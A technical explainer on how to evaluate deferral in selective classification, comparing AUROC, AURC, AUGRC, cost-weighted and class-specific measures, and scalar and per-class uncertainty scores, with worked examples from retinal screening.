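AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a deferral score ranks errors above correct predictions. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen error has a higher deferral score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. A value of 1 means that every error has a higher score than every correct prediction, and random scores average 0.5.

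The example has two errors and eight correct predictions, which make 16 pairs. In A, the error at rank 1 is more confident than all eight correct predictions, so the score gets those eight pairs wrong. The error at rank 10 is less confident than all of them, so it gets the other eight right. In B, four correct predictions are more confident than both errors and four are less confident, so the score again gets eight pairs right. AUROC is 8/16, or 0.5, for both.

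AUROC doesn't depend directly on how many errors the classifier makes, so it can mislead when a score comes with its own classifier. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out that a method that changes the network also changes which errors its score has to detect. Suppose a network makes 10 errors in 100 predictions, with an AUROC of 0.80. A change in training adds 10 errors, all with higher deferral scores than any correct prediction, while the old errors remain as hard to detect as before. AUROC rises to 0.90 even though accuracy drops from 90% to 80%. The team therefore recommended AURC as the main measure, since it penalizes both the classifier's errors and the score's failures to detect them.

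Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, chose AUROC for the opposite reason. They wanted to compare uncertainty scores, and an ensemble can look better than a single network on a risk-coverage curve simply because it is more accurate. Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. A clinic choosing between complete systems should count accuracy, while a researcher comparing how well scores detect errors should hold accuracy fixed.

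Calibration error does not measure deferral performance. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated two models with the same predictions and the same ranking, one with accurate confidence values and the other with values squeezed into the range from 0.9 to 1. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.02 for the first and 0.45 for the second, but AUROC was 0.82 for both.

### AUGRC

AUGRC is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert et al., 2024) introduced it as a replacement for AURC. Generalised risk is the number of errors among the kept cases divided by the total number of cases, including deferred ones.

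For A, generalised risk is 0.1 when the classifier keeps one to nine photographs and 0.2 when it keeps all ten. For B, it is 0 when the classifier keeps up to four photographs, 0.1 when it keeps five, and 0.2 when it keeps six to ten.

AUGRC of A = (9 × 0.1 + 0.2) / 10 = 0.11

AUGRC of B = (4 × 0 + 0.1 + 5 × 0.2) / 10 = 0.11

Under AUGRC, an error counts in proportion to the number of coverage levels at which the classifier keeps it. The errors at ranks 1 and 10 add 0.10 and 0.01, and those at ranks 5 and 6 add 0.06 and 0.05. AUGRC can therefore be read as the share of all cases that are undetected errors, averaged over coverage levels.

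Like AURC, AUGRC combines accuracy and ranking, but it does so through a simple formula. Traub and colleagues derive it for large samples:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × error rate + ½ × (error rate)²

The last term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. For the example, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.10 instead of 0.11. The difference equals the error rate divided by twice the number of cases, so it is negligible with thousands of photographs. When all scores use the same predictions, accuracy is constant, so the score with the higher AUROC always has the lower AUGRC.

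| Measure | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 25% | A |
| Risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% | B |
| Coverage at 15% risk | 90% | 40% | A |
| Coverage at 10% risk | 0% | 40% | B |
| AURC | 0.303 | 0.149 | B |
| Excess AURC | 0.272 | 0.118 | B |
| Normalised AURC | 1.61 | 0.70 | B |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| AUGRC | 0.11 | 0.11 | Tie |

### The argument for replacing AURC

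Selective risk is the probability that a patient's label is wrong, given that the system kept the photograph. Traub and colleagues accept it as the right measure once a clinic has fixed its threshold, but they object to averaging it over thresholds. A developer who doesn't yet know the threshold wants to know how often any case entering the system will end in an undetected error, and that rate has to be calculated over all cases, including the deferred ones.

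They also show that AURC can improve when both accuracy and ranking get worse. Suppose another classifier makes three errors on the ten photographs, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Its accuracy is 70% and its AUROC is 0.43, both lower than A's. But its AURC is 0.259, which is better than A's 0.303. Its AUGRC is 0.18, which is worse than A's 0.11. AUGRC avoids the problem because it always falls when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays the same.

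To see how much this matters in practice, the team used both AURC and AUGRC to rank 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, ranging from small photographs of house numbers to microscope images of tissue. They drew 500 bootstrap samples from each test set (random samples of the same size, drawn with replacement) and averaged the results over several training runs. The top three confidence scores changed on five of the six datasets when AUGRC replaced AURC.

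Some scores changed rank considerably. On a dataset of everyday objects, predictive entropy from dropout samples fell from fourth to ninth, and a score based on the entropy of a network trained with an option to abstain rose from seventh to second. These ranks are from the original test sets without bootstrapping, where the top three changed on only three of the six datasets.

A few confident errors can cause such changes, as in a comparison on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A learned abstention score had better accuracy and AUROC than predictive entropy from dropout, but a worse AURC. The network with the learned score made 446 errors, and four of the most confident caused the first peaks in its risk curve. The images behind such confident errors were ambiguous or mislabeled in the dataset, so the network may have been right about some of them.

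AURC is very sensitive to mistakes of this kind. On the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, a single error at rank 1 adds about 0.001 to AURC, roughly as much as all 446 errors together would add under a perfect ranking. The same error adds only 0.0001 to AUGRC, about a tenth of what the 446 errors would add under a perfect ranking.

A change of several places in the ranking can correspond to a difference few users would notice. On CIFAR-10, AUGRC averaged over training runs was 0.0044 for the learned score and 0.0047 for dropout entropy, which means an average of 44 and 47 undetected errors per 10,000 images.

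### Reasons to keep AURC

Generalised risk is selective risk multiplied by coverage, so AURC and AUGRC differ only in how they weight each coverage level. AURC weights all levels equally, while AUGRC gives 90% coverage nine times the weight of 10% coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) similarly describes AUGRC as a correction for a bias towards low coverage.

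Whether this is a bias depends on the use. A hospital that lets a model handle only the clearest 10% of scans needs to know whether the most confident predictions are reliable. If half of those predictions were wrong, generalised risk at that coverage would still be only 0.05, and the errors would barely raise AUGRC. No threshold can catch an error at rank 1 unless the hospital defers everything.

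*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) shows that AURC is a weighted average of the losses on individual cases, where each weight depends only on the case's confidence rank. The weights average 1 and increase with confidence, so errors on confident cases count more. With unlimited data, a case that is more confident than a share G of all cases has the weight −ln(1 − G). This is 0.69 for a case in the middle of the ranking and 4.6 for one more confident than 99% of the others. AUGRC's weights for the same two cases, rescaled to average 1, are 1 and 1.98.

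Zhou and colleagues also studied how well a finite test set estimates the AURC that unlimited data would give. The usual estimate is slightly biased but converges to the right value, with an error that shrinks roughly as the square root of ln(n)/n for n cases. They confirmed this trend on image and text datasets by splitting the test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases. The weights AURC gives to cases are least certain for the most confident ones, which count most. AURC is therefore usable with a reasonably large test set but can be misleading with a small one.

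The weighted form is also quick to compute and can serve as a training loss. AURC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.045 for one of the networks fine-tuned with this loss for 30 epochs, compared with 0.050 after fine-tuning with the standard loss. This is a practical reason to keep AURC, but it doesn't resolve the objection that the weights may suit the wrong users.

Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, argue that few real applications would discard more than half of their data. They measure excess AURC only between the coverage equal to the model's accuracy and full coverage. On ImageNet, excess AURC over the full range was 0.025 for one modern network and 0.042 for another of nearly equal accuracy. Over the restricted range, it was 0.0065 and 0.0064. Most of the first network's apparent advantage therefore came from coverage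 levels that a user might never choose.

The restriction reverses the order of A and B. From 80% to 100% coverage, the excess area is 0.0125 for A and 0.036 for B. However, the range's starting point depends on accuracy, so classifiers with very different accuracies are compared over different ranges. A fixed range, such as 70% to 95%, avoids this. Traub and colleagues also suggest computing AUGRC over part of the curve when some coverage levels are irrelevant.

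At any single coverage, selective and generalised risk differ only by a constant factor, so they rank all scores the same way. A clinic that knows how many cases its doctors can read should rely on the risk at the corresponding coverage. Researchers who don't know the coverage can report the areas under both risk curves, as *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) does, and treat a disagreement between them as a sign that the ranking of scores depends on coverage.

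### Errors with different costs

The calculations so far count every error as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC and excess AURC, while one makes worse errors. The result extends to any measure that uses only the order of right and wrong answers, including AUROC, and AUGRC when every error counts as 1.

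The remedy is to replace the count of errors with their cost. Suppose that one of the two errors in the ten-case example is a missed disease, which costs 10, and the other is a false alarm, which costs 1. A has the false alarm at rank 1 and the missed disease at rank 10. B has the missed disease at rank 5 and the false alarm at rank 6. Multiplying each error's contribution by its cost gives:

Cost-weighted AURC of A = 1 × 0.293 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.39

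Cost-weighted AURC of B = 10 × 0.085 + 1 × 0.065 = 0.91

A is now better, although B's AURC was half of A's before. A also has the lower cost-weighted AUGRC, at 0.20 against 0.65 for B. If A's two errors swapped places, its ordinary AURC would stay at 0.303, but its cost-weighted AURC would rise to 2.94.

### Class-specific measures

Many medical studies avoid setting costs and count only the errors they consider dangerous. Toure and Stephens use the critical false negative rate, which is the share of non-deferred critical cases that the classifier labels safe. Labelling a grade 3 photograph as grade 2 doesn't count as a miss, because both grades are critical and the patient still gets treatment. They also report a broader critical error rate, which counts such mistakes. They average the critical false negative rate over coverage, just as AURC averages the error rate.

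The critical false negative rate is the number of critical cases the classifier misses divided by the number left with it, so the divisor changes with the deferral policy. Each critical case the clinic defers makes the divisor smaller. If the classifier would have labelled most of the deferred critical cases correctly, the rate can rise while the number of missed patients falls.

A hypothetical clinic has 1,000 photographs, of which 100 are critical. The classifier labels 20 of the critical ones as safe. The clinic can defer 200 photographs to a doctor who makes no mistakes. Policy P defers 60 critical photographs, including 10 that the classifier would have missed. Policy Q defers 12 critical photographs, including 8 that the classifier would have missed.

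| | No deferral | Random deferral (on average) | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical cases kept | 100 | 80 | 40 | 88 |
| Critical cases missed | 20 | 16 | 10 | 12 |
| Critical false negative rate | 20% | 20% | 25% | 13.6% |
| Missed cases / all critical cases | 20% | 16% | 10% | 12% |

P has a higher critical false negative rate than random deferral or no deferral, yet it halves the number of missed patients. Q has by far the lowest rate but misses two more patients than P. Dividing the number of missed patients by all 100 critical cases removes this problem, and generalised risk divides by all cases for the same reason. The original rate is still useful for judging how far a doctor can trust the classifier with the critical cases it keeps, but it becomes unstable when few critical cases remain and is undefined when none do.

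Studies can avoid misunderstandings by reporting the counts. *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) reports a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases found) of 90% at about 80% coverage on one dataset, with 72 missed cases and 194 false alarms. Since the 72 missed cases are about 10% of the diseased cases the classifier kept, it kept about 700 of them.

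A low critical false negative rate means little unless the number of false alarms is also acceptable, because a classifier can avoid every miss by labelling nearly everyone diseased. In the same study, an ordinary network missed no cases on that dataset when the cut-off for disease was lowered to 0.03, but it produced 928 false alarms and correctly identified only 10% of the healthy cases.

A policy with a good average over coverage levels can also do poorly at the chosen threshold. Toure and Stephens note that a policy can do well at 50–70% coverage but poorly at 80%, where a clinic would use it.

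### Conditions of a fair comparison

Comparisons of uncertainty scores should use the same predictions for every score. With posterior samples, researchers can average the class probabilities once, take the predicted labels from that average, and then apply every score to those labels. If they instead compare an ensemble's score with the score of a single network, the ensemble's higher accuracy gives it an advantage before any predictions are deferred. On one of Bernhardt and colleagues' datasets, which contains scans of abdominal organs, single networks averaged 90.2% accuracy and ensembles averaged 92.1%.

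That team also trained all its standard networks with dropout and switched it on at prediction time only for the dropout score. Earlier studies had compared dropout with networks trained without it, which mixed the effect of dropout training with that of the score. When a learned score needs its own network, researchers should report accuracy and AUROC separately, along with a combined measure.

Researchers should set thresholds and other adjustable settings on data they don't use for the final test. Someone who saw the ten-case table might choose 90% coverage for score A because its risk is lowest there, at 11%. With another ten photographs, the second error could fall at rank 8, and the risk at 90% coverage would be 22%. *When should we trust the annotation?* therefore checks on held-out data whether the risk stays within the limit the user set.

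Adjustments made on separate data can still distort pooled results. The Pap smear study split its data into five parts and rescaled the probabilities differently for each. Pooling the parts mixed confidence values on different scales, so the pooled AURC could differ appreciably from the average of the five. It is fairer to compare rankings within each part.

Comparisons of uncertainty scores need repeated training runs as well as bootstrap intervals. A bootstrap interval shows how much a result might change with other test cases, but only with the trained network held fixed. Training the network again from a different random start might change its errors and reverse the ranking of two scores. Toure and Stephens computed their intervals from 200 bootstrap samples of the test set, so the intervals don't capture this variation. Bernhardt and colleagues trained most of their models five times,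 and Traub and colleagues combined bootstrapping with two to ten training runs per dataset.

Intervals for two scores on the same test cases can overlap even when one score is consistently better. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods in retinal screening, reports an AURC on diabetes of 0.167 (interval 0.154 to 0.180) for MaxProb and 0.165 (0.152 to 0.178) for total uncertainty from an ensemble. These results give no reason to prefer either score, but a more sensitive test would compute the difference in AURC on each bootstrap sample and see how often it changes sign.

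Every comparison also needs random deferral as a baseline, because ranking scores against each other does not show whether any of them is useful. On average, random deferral reduces undetected errors in proportion to the share of cases deferred. A score that cuts missed diseases by 20% when 20% of cases are deferred is therefore no better than chance.

Every score should also use the same information about costs. For a structured epistemic score, a fair baseline ranks photographs by the expected cost of keeping the label minus the cost of a review, using the averaged class probabilities and the same cost table. If the structured score still does better on the same labels, disagreement among the posterior samples has added information beyond those averages.

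## Computing single-number uncertainty scores

When all scores use the same labels and averaged probabilities, they differ only in what they compute from a case's posterior samples. A scalar score reduces the samples to one number, which doesn't show which classes the model confuses. MaxProb, predictive entropy and the margin between the top two classes depend only on the average of the samples. Mutual information and summed variance also depend on how much the samples differ.

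### Formulas and meanings

Suppose a model gives M probability vectors for one photograph. Let pₘ(k) be the probability of class k in vector m, and let p̄(k) be its average over the M vectors. The highest average probability is a, and the second highest is b. The Shannon entropy of a vector p is H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k), where a class with probability zero adds nothing.

| Score | Formula | Highest possible value with K classes | Works with one sample |
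|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 1 − a | 1 − 1/K | Yes |
| Margin score | 1 − (a − b) | 1 | Yes |
| Predictive entropy | H(p̄) | ln K | Yes |
| Mutual information | H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) | ln K | No |
| Summed variance | (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ (pₘ(k) − p̄(k))² | 1 − 1/K | No |

MaxProb, as in Chow's rule, is the error rate to expect if the probabilities are right.

The margin, a − b, measures how close the label is to changing. Moving half of it from the top class to the runner-up produces a tie. The deferral score is one minus the margin, so cases with small margins go to the doctor first. This score can rank cases differently from MaxProb. A photograph with average probabilities of (0.45, 0.40, 0.15, 0) has a margin score of 0.95 and a MaxProb score of 0.55. For a second photograph with (0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20), the scores are 0.80 and 0.60. The margin score defers the first photograph before the second,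 although the second is more likely to have the wrong label.

Raising e to the power of the predictive entropy gives the number of equally likely classes that would have the same entropy, so an entropy of 0.693 corresponds to two classes and 1.386 to four.

Mutual information is the expected drop in entropy from learning which of the sampled models is right. If the samples are identical, learning this would change nothing, so the score is zero. Summed variance is the average squared distance between the samples and their mean, and it is also zero in that case.

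Mutual information is more sensitive than summed variance to differences between small probabilities. Suppose two samples put the probability of a disease at 0.01 and 0.05 for one photograph, and at 0.48 and 0.52 for another. Summed variance is 0.0008 in both cases. Mutual information is about 0.0075 for the first photograph and 0.0008 for the second, because going from 0.01 to 0.05 is a much larger relative change.

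"Variance" can mean either the variance of the label itself, p̄(1 − p̄), which is high near a probability of 0.5 even when the samples agree, or the variance between samples, which is zero whenever they agree. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, prefers mutual information on the grounds that variance is high near 0.5 even when the samples agree, but this objection applies only to the variance of the label.

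### Computing cost

All five scores take very little computation. Even with 1,000 classes and ten samples, mutual information takes about 11,000 logarithms per image, far less work than one run of a modern network. A program also doesn't have to store the samples. Mutual information needs only running totals of the probabilities and the entropies, and summed variance needs only running totals of the probabilities and their squares.

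Producing the samples takes most of the computation. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues used ensembles of ten networks and ran dropout 100 times per image. Training on ImageNet took about 3 hours for a single network and 25 hours for an ensemble, on one graphics processor.

Test-time augmentation is a faster way to get several probability vectors. The program flips or rotates the image, runs the same trained network on each version and compares the outputs. Maganti used six versions of each retinal image, which was 3.1 times faster than 30 dropout runs. The resulting scores also detected errors better, with an AUROC of 0.881 against 0.722. These vectors are not strictly posterior samples, because they show how the output varies with the image rather than with the network's weights.

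### Where the scores agree and disagree

A more extreme version of the earlier pair of photographs shows how the five scores differ. The two photographs again have the same average but different samples. For the first, both samples are (0.5, 0.5). For the second, one sample is (1, 0) and the other is (0, 1).

| Score | Samples agree | Samples conflict |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin score | 1 | 1 |
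| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.693 |
| Summed variance | 0 | 0.5 |

Each sample for the second photograph has an entropy of zero, so subtracting the average entropy leaves 0.693. Each sample for the first photograph has an entropy of 0.693, so the subtraction leaves zero.

Scores that use only the average can also rank predictions differently, as MaxProb and entropy did in the earlier three-class example. Suppose the averages for four grades of disease are (0.60, 0.40, 0, 0) for photograph C and (0.65, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10) for photograph D.

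| Score | Photograph C | Photograph D | Deferred first |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 0.40 | 0.35 | C |
| Margin score | 0.80 | 0.50 | C |
| Predictive entropy | 0.673 | 1.025 | D |

In C, the model has narrowed the grade down to two candidates. In D, it gives its top grade a higher probability than in C and spreads the rest over three other grades. That spread raises the entropy without changing the chance that the label is wrong. If a doctor has time to review only one photograph and the probabilities are right, reviewing C leaves 0.35 expected errors and reviewing D leaves 0.40.

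When there are only two classes, MaxProb, the margin score and predictive entropy always rank photographs identically. The average probabilities are then a and 1 − a, where a is the larger, so a determines all three scores. MaxProb is 1 − a, the margin score is 2(1 − a), and the entropy falls steadily from 0.693 to 0 as a rises from 0.5 to 1. Mutual information and summed variance can still rank photographs differently because they don't depend on a alone.

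The same thing nearly happens with more classes when two of them hold almost all the probability. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules*, found that the top two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 held 98.9% of the probability on average. Scores based on the average produced almost the same curves on that dataset. A tie between MaxProb and entropy on such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that they would also tie on a task where the model often spreads its probability over three or four classes.

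### Matching the score to the loss

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, show more generally that the best score for selective prediction depends on the task's loss, the rule that assigns a penalty to a prediction once the true class is known. The best score is the total uncertainty measured with that loss.

To compute total uncertainty, pick one of the posterior samples at random and treat it as the truth. Draw a class from it, and apply the loss to the averaged prediction. The average penalty over all such draws is the total uncertainty. The usual scores follow from different choices of loss:

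| Loss | Penalty | Total uncertainty | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 1 if the label is wrong, otherwise 0 | MaxProb | Average shortfall of the chosen label |
| Log | −ln of the probability given to the true class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
| Brier | Squared distance between the probabilities and the true class | 1 − Σₖ p̄(k)² | Summed variance |

The epistemic part is how much the expected penalty would fall if the correct sample were known. For zero-one loss, it is the average gap between a sample's highest probability and its probability for the chosen label. The gap is zero for every sample that gives the chosen label its highest probability, however high or low that probability is. The aleatoric part is the rest of the total, the penalty that would remain even if the correct sample were known.

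The proof uses the AURC weights described earlier, which fall from 0.293 for the most confident of ten cases to 0.01 for the least confident. The expected area is the sum of each case's weight times its expected loss. This sum is smallest when the cases are ranked from lowest to highest expected loss, because the largest weights then multiply the smallest losses. For example, expected losses of 0.1 at rank 1 and 0.3 at rank 10 contribute 0.032 to the area, or 0.089 if they are swapped.

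If the loss is plain error, the expected loss is MaxProb, so the result extends the argument behind Chow's rule to other losses. The same order minimises the expected AUGRC, whose weights also decrease with rank.

Ranking by the epistemic part alone can defer one prediction ahead of another that is much more likely to be wrong. Suppose both samples for photograph E are (0.55, 0.45), and those for photograph F are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.4). Mutual information is 0 for E and 0.164 for F, so ranking by it puts F first. But the averages imply an error rate of 45% for E and only 20% for F. Both of F's samples also favour the same label, so finding out which sample is right wouldn't change the prediction.

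Hofman and colleagues point out that researchers often judge epistemic measures by how well they work for choosing which predictions to keep, although in theory total uncertainty is better suited to that task. A poor result on this test therefore does not show that an epistemic measure fails at its intended purpose. In their experiments, for example, mutual information was best for detecting unfamiliar images.

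The team tested the theory with a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on the class. They trained 20 trees on CoverType, a dataset for predicting forest type from map data. They ranked 10,000 test cases by each of the three total-uncertainty measures, computed the remaining loss under each of the three losses, and repeated the experiment three times. For each loss, the matching measure gave the best curve. The difference was clearest for zero-one loss, where MaxProb did best.

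Hofman and colleagues saw the same behaviour on a dataset of poker hands, and rankings based on total uncertainty did better than those based on its aleatoric or epistemic part. They show the results as curves without calculating the areas, so the experiments support the predicted order of the scores but don't show precisely how large the advantage is.

The ideal ranking in the theorem uses the true expected loss of each prediction, whereas total uncertainty uses the model's estimate of it. If the posterior samples estimate this loss poorly, another score may rank the errors better. The theorem must also use the loss that the clinic cares about. With a table of unequal costs, the same construction gives the expected cost of the label, as in the deferral rule derived earlier, instead of MaxProb.

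### MaxProb as a baseline

Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced the highest softmax probability in 2017 as a baseline for detecting both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs. The idea of rejecting cases by a network's strongest output is older. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, trace it in neural networks to 1989 work by Yann LeCun and colleagues, and Chow's rule is even older. After the 2017 paper, the score became a common reference point for later researchers. It needs no extra training and no second run of the network.

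Earlier studies reached different conclusions about how strong a baseline softmax confidence is. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (Hayta, Laus and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Holm and colleagues, in which softmax confidence was competitive with dropout for classifying text, and a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that it can fail when the test data differ from the training data.

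In the *probly* benchmark of November 2026, Hofman and colleagues compared 24 methods on ImageNet, using ResNet-50, a widely used image network, as the base model. They measured the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the accuracy on the kept images averaged over all rejection rates. An ordinary single network had an area of 0.927. Of the 23 other methods, six did better, two tied with it and 15 did worse.

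| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.935 | 0.997 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.982 |
| Single ordinary network | 0.927 | 0.993 |
| Dropout, 100 runs | 0.921 | 0.990 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.987 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.989 |

The ensemble raises average accuracy on ImageNet by 0.8 percentage points, which cuts the average error from 7.3% to 6.5%, or by about one error in nine. Whether that justifies ten times as many network runs depends on the application. Some of the improvement may come from the ensemble's more accurate labels.

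This is evidence for single networks, but it doesn't isolate the effect of MaxProb, because each method came with its own network and uncertainty measure. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how the five scores would compare on the same samples. The ranking also depends on the data, since the Bayesian network beat the single network on ImageNet but did clearly worse on CIFAR-10.

The last two methods in the table are evidential. An evidential network needs only one run and outputs a positive number for each class, representing the evidence for that class. Dividing these numbers by their total gives the class probabilities, and the total indicates how firm those probabilities are. Outputs of (2, 2) and (100, 100) both give probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), but the second pair represents far more evidence. In principle, the total can therefore distinguish a lack of knowledge from a borderline case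 without the extra computation an ensemble requires.

Both evidential methods nevertheless did worse than the single network on both datasets. The benchmark ranked evidential deep learning's predictions by predictive entropy and the posterior network's by MaxProb, both standard scores computed from each method's own class probabilities. The problem must therefore lie in the accuracy of these networks or in the probabilities they produce.

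Hayta and colleagues show that an ordinary softmax network is a special case of a simplified evidential classifier. If the evidence for each class is e raised to the power of the network's raw output for that class, dividing by the total evidence gives the softmax function. The simplified classifier applies the training loss directly to the class probabilities. The team proves that the difference between this loss and the original evidential loss shrinks as the total evidence grows. On Google Speech Commands, a dataset of short spoken words, selecting which predictions to keep worked about as well with the simplified versions as with the original.

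### Scores that beat MaxProb

Heng and Soh treat the problem as a statistical test of whether a label is right or wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for this test is the probability density of the input among correctly classified cases divided by its density among misclassified ones.

By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals the odds that the label is right divided by the classifier's overall odds of being right. If a classifier is right on 80% of all cases, its overall odds are 4. A case with a 90% chance of a correct label has odds of 9, so its ratio is 9/4, or 2.25. The ratio rises with the chance of a correct label, so MaxProb gives the best possible ranking if the top probability equals that chance. This agrees with the loss-matching result. Other scores can outperform MaxProb only by estimating the chance of an error better than the softmax output does.

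One candidate is the logit margin, the difference between a network's two highest logits, which are its raw outputs before the softmax function. For a single network, the margin equals ln(a/b), so it depends only on the ratio of the top two probabilities. It is 0.41 for photograph C and 1.47 for photograph D, so C is also deferred first under this score.

The team's own scores also use information about the training data. One compares how far an input is from the nearest training examples that the classifier labelled correctly and from the nearest ones it labelled wrongly. Another does the same with distances to class averages. The classifier is more likely to mislabel an input that is close to its past errors. The combined scores add one of these distance scores to a softmax-based score such as the logit margin.

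Heng and Soh kept each classifier fixed and changed only the score, so differences in AURC come only from how the scores rank predictions. They tested CLIP, a model that matches images with text descriptions, and EVA, an image classifier trained on labelled examples. They also tested a language model that classified Amazon reviews. For CLIP, they used a close variant of MaxProb.

| Classifier and test data | MaxProb | Logit margin | Best combined score |
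|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 0.0908 | 0.0483 | 0.0398 |
| CLIP, ImageNet plus sketches | 0.123 | 0.0684 | 0.0613 |
| EVA, ImageNet | 0.0332 | 0.0233 | 0.0226 |
| EVA, ImageNet plus corrupted images | 0.0641 | 0.0550 | 0.0512 |
| Language model, Amazon reviews | 0.122 | 0.124 | 0.119 |

On ImageNet, MaxProb has a much higher (worse) AURC than the best combined score. Most of the improvement comes from the logit margin, which takes as little compute as MaxProb and accounts for 83% of the gain with CLIP and 93% with EVA on plain ImageNet. The combined scores also need labelled examples. With only about one per class, the best combination for CLIP had an AURC of 0.0481, practically the same as the logit margin alone.

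The logit margin does well here even though MaxProb is the better score when the probabilities are right. A likely explanation is that ImageNet has 1,000 classes. The small probabilities of hundreds of irrelevant classes can add up to a substantial share, and errors in that share change MaxProb but not the logit margin. On the Amazon reviews, MaxProb was slightly better than the margin, and even the best combination improved on it by only 0.003. These results are a good reason to include the logit margin as a second baseline, but they don't show that one score is best for every classifier.

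Combining two kinds of uncertainty can also help in image segmentation, where a model assigns a class to every pixel. Maganti studied models that label each pixel in a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background, with the decision boundary at a vessel probability of 0.5. The proposed score multiplies the spread of the outputs by one minus the model's confidence, so it is high only when the outputs vary and their average is close to the boundary.

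With test-time augmentation, this score cut the error rate on the kept pixels by 55% while deferring 12% of all pixels. Another policy used the spread alone, with a separate threshold for each image, and cut the error rate by about 80% while deferring 25%. These results are hard to compare because the policies deferred different shares of pixels. All the main policies rely on the spread, so the experiment supports combining a spread-based score with closeness to the boundary. It does not show whether the product would beat closeness to the boundary alone, which ranks pixels the same way as MaxProb when there are two classes.

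### Calibration and temperature scaling

The simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues showed that poor calibration doesn't necessarily harm the ranking. The ranking suffers when the network is more overconfident on some inputs than on others. Suppose its confidence is 0.95 on blurred photographs, where it is right 70% of the time, and 0.85 on sharp ones, where it is right 85% of the time. MaxProb then defers the sharp photographs first, although the network's error rate is twice as high on the blurred ones.

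Temperature scaling is the standard correction for overconfidence. It divides the logits by a single number T before applying the softmax. Engineers choose T on held-out data so that the probabilities fit the true classes as well as possible. A value above 1 makes the probabilities more even, and a value below 1 makes them more extreme. The most probable class stays the same, so the predicted label does too.

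With two classes and a single network, temperature scaling also leaves the MaxProb ranking unchanged. With more classes, it can reverse the order of two cases. For example, if the averages for photographs C and D were the output of one network, MaxProb would be 0.40 for C and 0.35 for D at T = 1, so C would be deferred first. At T = 2, it would be 0.45 for C and 0.56 for D, so D would be deferred first. The order changes because the higher temperature gives more weight to D's three unlikely grades. Temperature scaling divides both photographs' logit margins by T, so the logit margin ranks them the same way at every temperature.

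The experiments give little reason to expect temperature scaling to improve deferral. In the *probly* benchmark, Hofman and colleagues report that it lowered the area under the accuracy-rejection curve from 0.927 to 0.914 on ImageNet and raised it from 0.993 to 0.994 on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted labels, so the drop on ImageNet probably comes from a poorer ranking. Maganti also found no improvement in deferral for retinal vessels. Calibration barely changed there either. The average gap between confidence and accuracy stayed at 0.038 for dropout and rose from 0.037 to 0.039 for test-time augmentation.

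Calibration still matters for the threshold, because Chow's rule needs MaxProb to match the actual error rate. A clinic can instead use whichever score ranks its errors best and measure the model's error rate at each level of that score on held-out cases. It can then defer cases at every level where the error rate exceeds the rate at which a review becomes worthwhile. If the error rate rises steadily with the score, this gives a usable threshold without changing the order of the cases.

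## Computing uncertainty for each class

Two photographs can have the same mutual information even when the model confuses different classes. Suppose two posterior samples assign the four grades of retinopathy probabilities of (0.8, 0.2, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0) for photograph G, and (0.8, 0, 0, 0.2) and (0.4, 0, 0, 0.6) for photograph H. The model labels both photographs grade 0, with a mutual information of 0.086. The other scalar scores are also equal, because none of them changes when classes swap places. But the samples for G differ over two grades that need no treatment, while those for H differ over whether the patient has severe disease.

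Structured epistemic scores break this disagreement down by class or by pair of classes, so a clinic can act on the part that involves a critical class. The scores differ mainly in how much weight they give to disagreement about improbable classes, which matters because critical classes are often rare.

### Per-class variance

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) turns a problem with K classes into K yes-or-no questions, such as "is this grade 3?". Each posterior sample gives a probability p of "yes". Let m and v be the mean and variance of p over the samples. Under squared error, the total uncertainty about the class is m(1 − m). The aleatoric part is the mean of p(1 − p), and the epistemic part is v. For grade 3 in photograph H, the total is 0.24, of which 0.20 is aleatoric and 0.04 epistemic. Adding v over all classes gives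 the summed variance.

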